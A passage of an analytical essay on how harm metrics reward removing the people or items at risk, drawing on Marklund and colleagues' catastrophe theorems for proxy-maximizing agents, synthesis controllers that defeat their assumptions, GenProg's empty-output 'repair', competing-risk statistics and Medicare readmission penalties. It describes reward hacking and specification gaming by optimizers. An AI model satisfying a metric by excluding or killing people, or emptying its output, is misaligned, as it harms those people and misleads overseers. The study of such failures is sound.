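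In the 1,000-person example, the treatment alone is enough if the developer accepts an expected count of 15, but only plans that remove people can meet a target of 10.

### Competence and catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues offer a formal argument that objectives of this general kind lead to disaster. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent produced them. A cancer rate calculated from a finished register is consequentialist in this sense. In their model, the designer's true reward $r^*$ gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy, $\hat r$. They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

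- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from optimizing a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot maximizing some arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

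Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the uninformed function. Their first theorem is that an agent whose expected true reward reaches the threshold must have a proxy satisfying

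$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\middle\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right).$$

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p$ is an upper limit on how likely a capable agent is to reach any particular outcome when it tries, averaged over possible environments. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It grows without limit as $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ approaches zero.

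The theorem has three main conditions. First, once the true reward is known, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. Second, the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about. Third, the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others.

The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. In each contingency, the proxy has to rank a good outcome above all other attainable outcomes. If any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, this requires about a million good outcomes.

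The bound depends heavily on the values used. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. An outcome in their model is the entire future record of what the agent observes, so specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

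The third condition is hard to accept for a harm measure. A short rule such as "the patients must be alive" marks a vast number of outcomes as bad at once, which it couldn't do if their values were independent. A second theorem allows for some dependence by grouping outcomes into cells that share one value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes within a cell are all attainable in the same circumstances. That seems unlikely for removal, because a hospital can nearly always bring about some future record in which everyone enrolled is alive and has had their scans, even though it can almost never bring about one exact record.

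Ruling out removal would not make the objective safe in other respects. The theorems are about safety in general, so they give some reason to suspect that every fixed objective fails to penalize something harmful, but little reason to expect that it will be removal. Marklund and colleagues themselves say that a designer can typically patch any particular failure once someone has identified it, and people have already identified removal.

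They also claim that the danger comes from competence. Under their conditions random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent acting at random on the grid's software would struggle to get even one change accepted. Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that pays a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies can turn out better than others in the actual environment, then some combination of proxy and optimization strength lets this agent do better than $V_0$, however few bits the designer supplies. The theorem does not show how to find that combination.

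Competence is clearly the danger in the case of killing everyone, but it may not be for exclusion and censoring. These take so little skill that limiting the agent's capabilities could leave it unable to prevent harm but still able to remove people.

The theorems also assume that the agent actively maximizes a proxy fixed in advance. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues do not determine when such a model is safe. They suggest studying whether designers can prevent catastrophe by updating the objective as the agent works.

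### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

In reactive synthesis, software builds a controller from a logical specification. The controller provably satisfies the specification, so premise 5 is true by design. There is no doubt about whether the controller interpreted the request correctly or learned the right objective from training.

A typical specification has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the controller meets its guarantees". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. "If a patient on this ward has a fever, a nurse knows about it" is therefore true of a ward with no patients. Logicians call this vacuous truth. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), which looks for assumptions that make a specification achievable, gives the extreme case, in which an assumption that is always false makes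 the specification trivially achievable.

The controller can violate the specification only in situations where the assumptions hold, so those situations correspond to the population at risk. A controller that makes the assumptions false removes those situations.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, assuming that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

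Their formal example is a system that receives requests, $r$, and can issue grants, $g$:

$$\left(\mathsf{GF}\,r \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\big(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg r\;\mathsf{W}\;g)\big)\right)\;\rightarrow\;\mathsf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,g).$$

$\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or at some later time", and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", so $\mathsf{GF}\,r$ means that requests keep coming forever. $\neg r\;\mathsf{W}\;g$ means that there is no request until there is a grant, and no request ever if no grant comes. The specification therefore assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting a grant. Under these assumptions, the system must grant each request at the next step.

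The system can satisfy this specification by never granting anything. After the first request, the environment must either make another request, which breaks the assumption against repeats, or wait forever for a grant, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. Either way, an assumption fails, so the specification is satisfied.

Bloem and colleagues use tables of scores to show what standard synthesis leaves out. The scores below apply their standard table and their table for a cooperative system to the coach. Only the order of the numbers matters.

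| Outcome | Standard | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| No injury, match won | 1 | 1 |
| Player injured, match won | 1 | 0.75 |
| No injury, match lost | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player injured, match lost | 1 | 0 |

Standard synthesis gives an injured, losing team the same score as a healthy, winning one. This weakens premise 4 further. Removal doesn't have to be easier or more reliable than doing the job. It only has to score as well, and then the choice may depend simply on which strategy the algorithm happens to construct.

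*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools "regularly" produce such controllers, and gives an example from a tool called slugs. Two robots share a maze of six cells, three across and two down, and can cross between the rows only in the middle column. The first robot has to keep visiting the upper-left and lower-right corners. The specification assumes that the second robot will keep visiting the other two corners, so it cannot block the middle forever. In the controller that slugs built, the first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower-left corner and stays there. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails, and the specification no longer requires the first robot to visit its own corners.

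Exceptions written into a guarantee can create a similar loophole. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a toy forklift to deliver cargo. Its main guarantee was that it would keep dropping off cargo unless someone kept pressing the emergency switch or the forklift kept meeting low obstacles. A forklift that kept finding low obstacles would satisfy this guarantee without delivering anything.

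### Repairs and their limits

One repair is to change what counts as satisfying the specification. Synthesis tools often use GR(1), a restricted logic in which synthesis is fast enough to be practical. A safety requirement is one whose violation can be detected at a definite moment. Under GR(1)'s strict rules, the system must meet its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions. This fixes the first version of the request example, because the system breaks its guarantee at the step after the first request, before the environment has broken any safety assumption.

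But Bloem and colleagues show that the problem returns if the system guarantees only that it will grant each request eventually, instead of at the next step. The system can then put off granting a request forever, and no one can say at any point that it has broken the guarantee.

Another repair is to prohibit the controller from defeating the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues describe three versions, from work by D'Ippolito and others:

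- A best-effort system may make the assumptions fail only if no other system that achieves the guarantees could have let them hold from that point.
- An assumption-preserving system never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions.
- Assumption compatibility is a condition on the specification. The environment must be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does, and then every controller built from the specification is assumption-preserving.

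Engineers can check assumption compatibility by swapping the roles of the system and the environment and then running the synthesis algorithm. But the condition is so strict that it would reject the maze, where either robot can block the other, even though a good controller exists.

To find that controller, Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness, which says that at every point there must be some continuation in which the environment meets its liveness assumptions, those about things that must keep happening. Their algorithm has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. In the maze, the first robot now waits while the second passes through, and both keep visiting their corners. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also shows how to build controllers that do not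 prevent any assumption from holding, even when they could.

Majumdar and colleagues' method covers only GR(1) specifications and only liveness assumptions. It also requires only that the environment can still meet its assumptions, so a controller could make meeting them very difficult and still qualify. An auditor would have to examine the controller itself to check this requirement, because it concerns what could have happened at each point, and a record covers only what did happen. To check that a hospital agent left every patient able to get a scan, an auditor would likewise have to examine the agent itself.

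Engineers can also look for the flaw before building anything. This is useful because synthesis begins without an existing system to compare the specification against, as Ehlers and Raman (2014) point out in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe a test in which engineers replace the guarantees with one that is impossible to meet and check whether the system can still satisfy the specification. If it can, it must be doing so by making the assumptions fail. The tools described in *Spectra* (2019) can then display the strategy and identify a minimal set of assumptions that allows it.

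A similar test should work for harm measures. A hospital could run its agent in a simulation where treatments have no effect. If the agent's score still improves, something other than prevention is responsible.

Conner and colleagues' software for building robot controllers runs this test but only reports the result as a diagnosis, without blocking the controller. It does block controllers that fail a separate check for dead ends. They found this check necessary because, with one way of writing the assumptions about retrying failed actions, some controllers satisfied the specification but could enter loops from which the robot would never reach its goal.

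In their 2014 comparison, Bloem and colleagues found no approach that met all four of their aims: to be correct, to do as well as possible when assumptions fail, to keep trying when success is uncertain, and to cooperate with the environment.

### The sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, favouring versions that pass more tests. Its developers look back on it in Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk by one of the developers, describes a trial by MIT Lincoln Labs on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg repaired the program by making it always output nothing.

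*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) explains that the tests scored an empty list as not being out of order. This is vacuous truth again, because a list is out of order only if some number comes before a smaller one, and an empty list contains no numbers. The numbers in the output are the population at risk, since any of them could be in the wrong place, and GenProg removed them all. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out.

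All five premises were true here. The tests checked only the order of the output, GenProg could change what the output contained, nothing penalized missing numbers, deleting the output was easier than fixing the program, and GenProg optimized the test score as written. GenProg could do this without understanding sorting and with very little competence.

Weimer describes a similar case involving a web server. GenProg had to pass five tests and close a security hole in the feature that lets users send data to the server, and it did this by removing the feature. Adding a sixth test was enough to produce a high-quality repair, and more tests also improved the repair of the sorting program. Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program could pass any given test.

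## Deaths that prevent the measured harm

A medical counterpart to Weimer's question about empty programs is whether a drug that kills every patient could succeed in a clinical trial. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary trial in which it would. The trial tests whether estrogen reduces deaths from prostate cancer among patients who have the disease. In it, estrogen immediately kills everyone who takes it by causing heart disease. In the placebo group, at least one patient dies of prostate cancer during the study, and nobody dies of anything else. Nobody in the estrogen group lives long enough to die of prostate cancer, so estrogen cuts the risk of dying from it to zero.

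The data contain no errors. The result would be the same if the researchers had assigned patients at random, followed all of them to the end and recorded every cause of death correctly. Estrogen does prevent deaths from prostate cancer here, because some patients would have died of it without the drug and none do with it.

### Total and direct effects

Young and colleagues distinguish two effects that the researchers might want to measure. Let $Y^{1}$ equal 1 if a patient would die of prostate cancer by the end of the study on estrogen, and 0 if not. Let $Y^{0}$ be the same patient's outcome on placebo. Researchers can see only one of these for each patient, but random assignment lets them estimate the average of both. The total effect is

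$$\Pr[Y^{1}=1]-\Pr[Y^{0}=1].$$

The total effect covers every way the drug changes the number of cancer deaths, including by killing patients in some other way. If 30% of the placebo group die of prostate cancer, the total effect in the imaginary trial is a reduction of 30 percentage points.

The controlled direct effect is the difference the drug would make if something prevented all deaths from other causes in both groups:

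$$\Pr[Y^{1,\,d=0}=1]-\Pr[Y^{0,\,d=0}=1].$$

Here $d=0$ means that an imagined intervention prevents those deaths. A drug can't improve this figure by killing people, because the intervention would keep them alive. The imaginary trial provides no information about the direct effect, because everyone who took estrogen died before its effect on a tumour could be seen.

The direct effect is hard to define exactly, even though it may sound like what the researchers wanted. Nobody knows how to prevent all other deaths, and different ways of doing so might affect the cancer differently. Young and colleagues also discuss infections caught in hospital, for which going home is a competing event. A hospital could keep some patients longer, but it would never keep every patient who had recovered. Hospital records therefore contain few or no recovered patients who stayed, and researchers would have to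 guess how many recovered patients would have caught an infection if they had stayed.

The total effect requires much less guesswork. In a randomised trial with no dropouts, researchers only need to compare the share of each group that died of prostate cancer. But a lethal drug can lower that share.

The choice of effect also determines whether a death from another cause counts as censoring, which statisticians have often debated. Young and colleagues define a censoring event as one that leaves the patient's later outcomes of interest unknown. By this definition, a fatal heart attack is not censoring for the total effect, because the patient will never die of prostate cancer. It is censoring for the direct effect, because no one knows whether the patient would have died of the cancer had they survived the heart attack.

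Young and colleagues point out that researchers can expose a lethal drug by reporting its total effect on other deaths as well. In the imaginary trial, a 30-point fall in cancer deaths would appear next to a 100-point rise in deaths from heart disease. This is enough to warn a human reader, but it does not change the incentive of an optimizer whose score includes only the first figure. (Counting all deaths together would change the incentive, although the result would no longer be about prostate cancer.)

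Researchers can sometimes assume that a treatment doesn't affect the competing event. For example, if the only other deaths in a trial of healthy people are from car crashes, the total effect probably doesn't include any reduction in harm that comes from killing people. But this assumption may be false for an optimizer that can cause car crashes.

### Which risks and hazards reward killing

Young and colleagues list two risks (chances of suffering the harm by a given date) and three hazards that statisticians use when there are competing events. The five differ in how they treat people who have died of something else.

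The table applies them to the earlier example of 900 people with a 1% yearly risk and 100 with a 20% risk. In the example, nobody dies of another cause unless an optimizer kills them on the first day. The table shows risks for the first year and hazards for the second.

| Quantity | Common names | Nobody killed | 100 high-risk people killed | 500 low-risk people killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if competing events were eliminated | Net risk, marginal cumulative incidence | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
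| Risk without eliminating them | Crude risk, cause-specific cumulative incidence | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Hazard if competing events were eliminated | Marginal hazard | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Hazard without eliminating them | Subdistribution hazard | 2.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Hazard among people still alive | Cause-specific hazard | 2.6% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The crude risk is the cumulative incidence over the starting group, which falls whoever is killed.

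The subdistribution hazard has the same weakness. Its denominator includes everyone who has not suffered the harm, even people who have died of something else and can never suffer it. Killing someone before they suffer the harm keeps them out of the numerator and leaves them in the denominator permanently.

The cause-specific hazard leaves the dead out of the denominator, so, like the other ratios, it can fall or rise depending on who dies. Killing 500 low-risk people raises it from 2.6% to 4.2%, because high-risk people then make up a larger share of the group.

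Killing people doesn't change the net risk or the marginal hazard, since both describe what would happen if nobody died of anything else. But that situation is hypothetical, so an optimizer with either one as its objective would have to be scored on an estimate, and killing can change the estimate.

Suppose the optimizer kills 50 of the 100 high-risk people. A statistician who knows which people were high-risk can correct for this by counting each of the 50 survivors twice. If the optimizer chose its victims at random, about 10 of those survivors suffer the harm and count as 20. Adding the 9 harms expected in the low-risk group gives 29, so the estimate is 2.9%, which matches the true net risk. But if the optimizer could tell which 20 of the 100 were going to be harmed, it could include all 20 among its 50 victims. None of the survivors would then suffer the harm, so counting them twice would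 add nothing, and the estimate would be 0.9% instead of 2.9%.

The correction depends on an assumption that Young and colleagues call exchangeability. Here it means that, among people who look the same in the statistician's data, those who die of other causes would have been no more likely to suffer the harm than those who survive. An optimizer with better information than the statistician can violate this assumption. The correction also requires some survivors of each type, a condition called positivity. Killing all 100 high-risk people violates this condition, because no high-risk survivors remain to be counted twice.

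### Why comparing survivors misleads

Randomisation makes two groups alike at the start of a trial, but after the first interval the hazard is calculated only from people who have not yet suffered the harm. If the treatment has changed who those people are, the two groups are no longer alike.

Suppose a treatment halves everyone's risk in the first year and does nothing in the second. Both groups in the trial start with the same mix of high-risk and low-risk people as in the example above. In the second year, the hazard is 2.74% in the treated group and 2.57% in the untreated group, because the treatment protected some high-risk people in the first year and so left more of them at risk in the second. The treatment therefore looks slightly harmful that year, although it has no effect on anyone. The risk over both years correctly reflects the treatment's benefit, at 4.1% with the treatment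 and 5.4% without it.

A lethal drug can cause the opposite error and appear strongly protective. If it kills the high-risk people on the first day and then does nothing, the second-year hazard among its survivors is about 0.39 times the hazard without treatment, even though the drug has not protected any of them.

Young and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram. An unmeasured feature of patients, such as frailty, affects their risk of suffering the harm both early and late. When researchers look only at patients who escaped the early harm, they create an association between treatment and frailty that was absent at the start. This can happen with any of the three hazards, even when the data are good enough to estimate the direct effect on risk correctly.

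For this reason, Young and colleagues advise against routinely using any hazard to measure a treatment's effect when competing events exist, although earlier guidance had recommended comparing cause-specific hazards in research on the causes of disease. They still use hazards as a step in calculating risks, which avoids the problem because the final comparison includes everyone who started in each group.

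### A real estrogen trial

Young and colleagues then apply these ideas to a real trial, which randomly assigned 502 patients with prostate cancer to four groups. They compare the 125 patients who received a high dose of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic estrogen, with the 127 who received a placebo. During the five years they study, prostate cancer killed 26 patients in the estrogen group and 35 in the placebo group. Other causes killed 63 in the estrogen group and 54 in the placebo group, so each group had 89 deaths.

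Two methods estimate the effects. The parametric g-formula uses statistical models of the monthly risk of each kind of death to predict what would happen if everyone took estrogen or everyone took placebo. Inverse probability weighting gives extra weight to some of the patients who stay under observation, so that they represent similar patients who left. A risk ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with estrogen.

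| Effect of estrogen after 60 months | Estimated risk ratios | Span of the 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on prostate cancer deaths | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.47 to 1.32 |
| Total effect on other deaths | 1.19 to 1.28 | 0.90 to 1.61 |
| Direct effect on prostate cancer deaths | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.56 to 1.59 |

These estimates fit the explanation that estrogen prevented some cancer deaths by causing other deaths first. Cancer deaths fall, other deaths rise, and most of the apparent protection disappears when the calculation removes other deaths. But every interval includes 1, so the trial is also consistent with estrogen having no effect on either kind of death.

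The direct effect is especially uncertain. To estimate it, Young and colleagues had to assume that age, daily activity, haemoglobin and history of heart disease at the start of the trial accounted for everything linking the two kinds of death. The data contain no later measurements of health, so if a patient became weaker in the third year and more likely to die of either cancer or heart disease, the estimate would not account for this. The total effects depend less on such assumptions because nobody dropped out before month 50.

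An optimizer minimizing deaths from prostate cancer would still choose estrogen on these figures, even though the same number of patients died in each group.

### Fining hospitals for readmissions

The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program cuts payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of going home. This gives hospitals a financial reason to keep the number of returning patients down, and a patient's death can lower that number. The estrogen trial, by contrast, did not reward anyone for deaths from heart disease.

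MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare and had recommended such penalties in 2008, describes the programme in its *Mandated report* (2018). Congress created the programme in March 2010, and in October 2012 Medicare began penalizing hospitals for excess readmissions of patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. The maximum penalty later rose from 1% to 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments for inpatient care. In 2018 Medicare penalized 81% of hospitals, by an average of $217,000 each. The penalty for one excess heart failure readmission was almost five times the cost of the original stay.

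The economist Gupta (2020), in *Online Appendix*, gives the formula for the penalty rate:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k}\max\left[0,\;r_k-1\right]\,b_k.$$

For each condition $k$, $r_k$ compares the hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients like its own, and $b_k$ is what Medicare paid the hospital to treat that condition. $B$ is the hospital's total basic payment. The formula does not count deaths, and having fewer readmissions than expected for one condition does not reduce a hospital's penalty for another.

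Patients who die at home can't be readmitted, but they stay in the denominator of the readmission rate. Fischer, Lingsma and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?*, reviewed 102 papers and identified this as one way the rate can give a false picture of care. They suggest linking hospital records to death records and removing patients who have died from the denominator.

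Excluding patients who die from the denominator of a readmission rate helps only a little. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients, and 20 of them would return within 30 days. If five of those 20 die at home first, the readmission rate falls from 20% to 15%. Excluding the dead raises it only to 15.8% (15 of 95). The rate is then a proportion of the remaining patients rather than a cumulative incidence among everyone discharged, but it still falls when high-risk patients die.

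Before the penalties began, some hospitals with high readmission rates argued that they were saving lives by bringing patients back at the first sign of trouble. KFF Health News' *Higher Hospital Readmissions Aren't Linked To Fewer Deaths, Study Finds* reports a test of this claim using data on Medicare patients treated between 2005 and 2008. For heart failure, hospitals with lower death rates tended to have slightly more readmissions, but researchers found no such relationship for heart attacks or pneumonia.

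### Whether more patients died

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays between April 2005 and March 2015. They divided the decade into four 30-month periods: two before Congress created the programme, one between its creation and the first penalties, and one after penalties began. They calculated how the share of discharged patients who died within 30 days changed from each period to the next, adjusting for differences in patients' recorded health. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

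| Condition | Before the programme | After its announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Mortality after heart failure was already rising and then rose faster, while mortality after pneumonia had been almost flat and then began to rise. In both cases, the extra deaths were mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, estimated in IDSE's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) that if the policy was responsible for the increase, it may have led to 10,000 additional deaths over five years.

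Wadhera and colleagues found weaker evidence when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which includes deaths in hospital. By this measure, mortality after heart failure rose faster once Congress announced the programme, but mortality did not change significantly for any condition when penalties began. One possible reason is that hospitals were sending very ill patients home sooner, so deaths that would once have happened on the ward happened after discharge. Wadhera and colleagues reply that, for this to explain the result, the shift would have had to speed up just as the programme began. The increase also remained when they left out patients in hospice care.

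Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same Medicare records. They calculated mortality for each month from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether its trend changed when Congress announced the programme or when penalties began. Readmissions turned sharply downwards after the announcement, but the trend in mortality after discharge did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions. Mortality after discharge had begun rising around 2007 for heart failure and 2006 for pneumonia, several years before the programme. Deaths in hospital were falling, and when Khera and colleagues combined them with deaths in the 30 days after discharge, adjusted mortality fell for all three conditions.

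The two sets of results are closer for heart failure than their conclusions suggest. Wadhera and colleagues compare averages over 30 months, while Khera and colleagues measure slopes per month. If mortality follows a straight line that bends at the announcement, a change in the monthly slope alters the difference between successive 30-month averages by 15 times as much. Khera and colleagues estimate that the heart failure slope rose by 0.006 percentage points a month, which corresponds to 0.09 points on Wadhera and colleagues' scale. The upper end of their confidence interval, 0.015 a month, corresponds to about 0.22 points, almost exactly the acceleration Wadhera and colleagues found. The lack of a significant change in Khera and colleagues' heart failure results is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

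The choice of baseline may explain some of the remaining difference. If mortality was flat until the start of 2007 and then rose by a steady 0.007 points a month, as Khera and colleagues' figures roughly suggest, it was flat for most of Wadhera and colleagues' first period. Their method would then show an acceleration of about 0.05 points at the announcement, nearly a quarter of what they found, even though the trend had not changed since 2007.

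The two studies do conflict on pneumonia. The upper end of Khera and colleagues' interval corresponds to an acceleration of only 0.03 points, against 0.22 in Wadhera and colleagues' study. The studies adjusted for illness differently, which may matter because hospitals were increasingly recording severe pneumonia as sepsis or respiratory failure. But that shift in recording would have left healthier patients in the pneumonia group, so it does not obviously explain a rise in deaths.

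Later studies mostly confirm a rise in deaths after heart failure but disagree about its cause. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) found that mortality increased among white patients with heart failure, but pneumonia trends were stable. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* lists a study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi of 124,287 heart failure records, in which adjusted mortality rose significantly during the penalty phase.

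Khera, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives*, tested whether the programme might have caused deaths by leading hospitals to turn away patients who needed a bed. If so, mortality should have risen among patients who returned and received care only in an emergency department or observation unit, but it did not. The study could not rule out harm to patients who never came back. UT Southwestern's *Study challenges concerns over hospital readmission reduction practices* (2020) suggests that some of the rise in deaths may have come from more people receiving end-of-life care after leaving hospital.

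MedPAC found "no compelling evidence" that the programme had increased mortality. It noted that heart failure admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016, probably because doctors were treating milder cases without admitting them. The patients still admitted would then have been sicker on average, and a larger share would have died even with equally good care. MedPAC was judging a policy it had recommended, but its explanation is plausible, and Wadhera and colleagues also mention it as a possibility.

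### How hospitals lowered their readmissions

Even if the programme caused every extra death that Wadhera and colleagues found, deaths could explain only a minority of the fall in readmissions. By the last period, mortality was 0.47 percentage points above its earlier trend for heart failure and 0.62 points above it for pneumonia. MedPAC found that readmissions fell by 2.2 and 1.7 points respectively between 2010 and 2016. If every one of those extra deaths had prevented a readmission, they would account for about a fifth of the fall for heart failure and just over a third for pneumonia. (The two studies cover slightly different years, so these are rough limits.)

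Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, provides more direct evidence of how hospitals responded. Gupta separated the penalty's effect from the national trend by comparing hospitals that had much more to lose from the penalty with hospitals that had less. The penalty accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. About half of the fall came from better care, and the rest from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Deaths from heart attacks decreased. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the penalty led to 5% fewer readmissions and 3% lower mortality within 30 days.

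*Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) also found signs of selective admission in data on 9.9 million patients. After the programme began, emergency departments readmitted 1.4% fewer of the discharged patients who came back. Readmissions also fell by 1.2% for symptoms that usually call for admission, which is more worrying than a fall among patients who could safely go home.

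Selective admission can lower the readmission figure because readmission is partly the hospital's own decision. It differs from removal, since a patient whom the hospital sends home stays in the denominator and can still come back. If the patient then dies at home, they can no longer be readmitted, so the lower figure becomes permanent.

Hospitals may have barely responded to the penalties. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier studies used methods that could not reliably separate the programme's effect from other changes. They used a regression-kink design, which relies on the fact that a hospital pays nothing until its readmissions exceed the expected number, after which the penalty grows with each excess readmission. If the penalties reduced readmissions, later readmissions should show a bend at that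 point. The study found little effect.

They give several reasons why this is plausible. Hospitals have trouble predicting which readmissions they could prevent, and no single method of preventing them works consistently. Penalties also depend heavily on differences between patients that Medicare's adjustment misses. About 53% of hospitals paid a penalty in each of the programme's first five years, so many had little reason to expect that better care would spare them. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) estimates that correcting for unmeasured differences between patients would still move $284 million to $297 million in penalties between hospitals each year.

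If Ziedan and Kaestner are right, the programme probably did not kill many people by discouraging readmissions, though hospitals could still have diverted money or staff from other care. If Gupta is right, hospitals changed whom they admitted but also improved care, and these changes could have opposite effects on deaths.

### What the dispute can show about intent

None of these studies shows that anyone at a hospital wanted patients to die. They rely mainly on insurance and hospital records, which show that a patient did not return to a ward but not why. A doctor may have wrongly sent the patient home, or the patient may have refused to go back or died before an ambulance arrived. Wadhera and colleagues say that their study cannot establish cause or mechanism, and they describe any pressure on doctors to avoid readmissions as inadvertent. Co-author Robert Yeh said in AJMC's *HRRP May Have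 Done More Harm for Patients With Heart Failure* that "we can't always predict the consequences of applying external incentives to medical care".

Gupta's results are evidence that hospitals adjusted admissions in response to financial incentives, which is some evidence that they intended to lower readmissions. Intending to lower readmissions is very different from intending deaths, and a doctor could have thought that each patient would recover just as well at home.

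An incentive can be harmful without that intention, however. Wadhera and colleagues note that the rewards for reducing readmissions were up to 10 to 15 times as large as those for reducing mortality. A manager comparing two discharge policies by their readmission penalties could choose the one under which more patients died, because the penalty figures did not include the deaths.

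## Excluding people before they are counted

A surgeon with a published death rate may refuse the patients most likely to die. This excludes them before treatment, whereas readmission penalties concern patients a hospital has already treated.

Many exclusions have nothing to do with a score. A trial of a blood thinner leaves out people with bleeding ulcers because the drug could kill them, and a surgeon should refuse a patient whom the operation would probably harm. A useful test of a rule's legitimacy is whether people would apply it the same way if nobody published the results.

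*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked heart surgeons in New York about two patients with the same risk of dying in surgery. One needed a coronary bypass, for which the state publishes death rates, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which it does not. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Some may have had a medical reason, since a torn aorta usually kills people who go untreated, but publication is probably part of the explanation because the surgical risks were equal.

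### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The two states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might still avoid sick patients. Doctors can see things that the state's database does not record, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Results for sick patients also vary more, so a surgeon who does few operations could lose their reputation through bad luck. And if poor surgeons do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, they can hide the difference by treating only those. In one survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

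To test whether this happened, Dranove and colleagues needed a group of patients whom surgeons could not choose. They used elderly Medicare patients in hospital with a heart attack, because nearly all heart attack patients who survive long enough are admitted. In 1994, about 16% of these patients had bypass surgery within a year. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states, using records of 1.77 million heart attack patients and 968,000 bypass patients. It used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year to measure how ill they had been.

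After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

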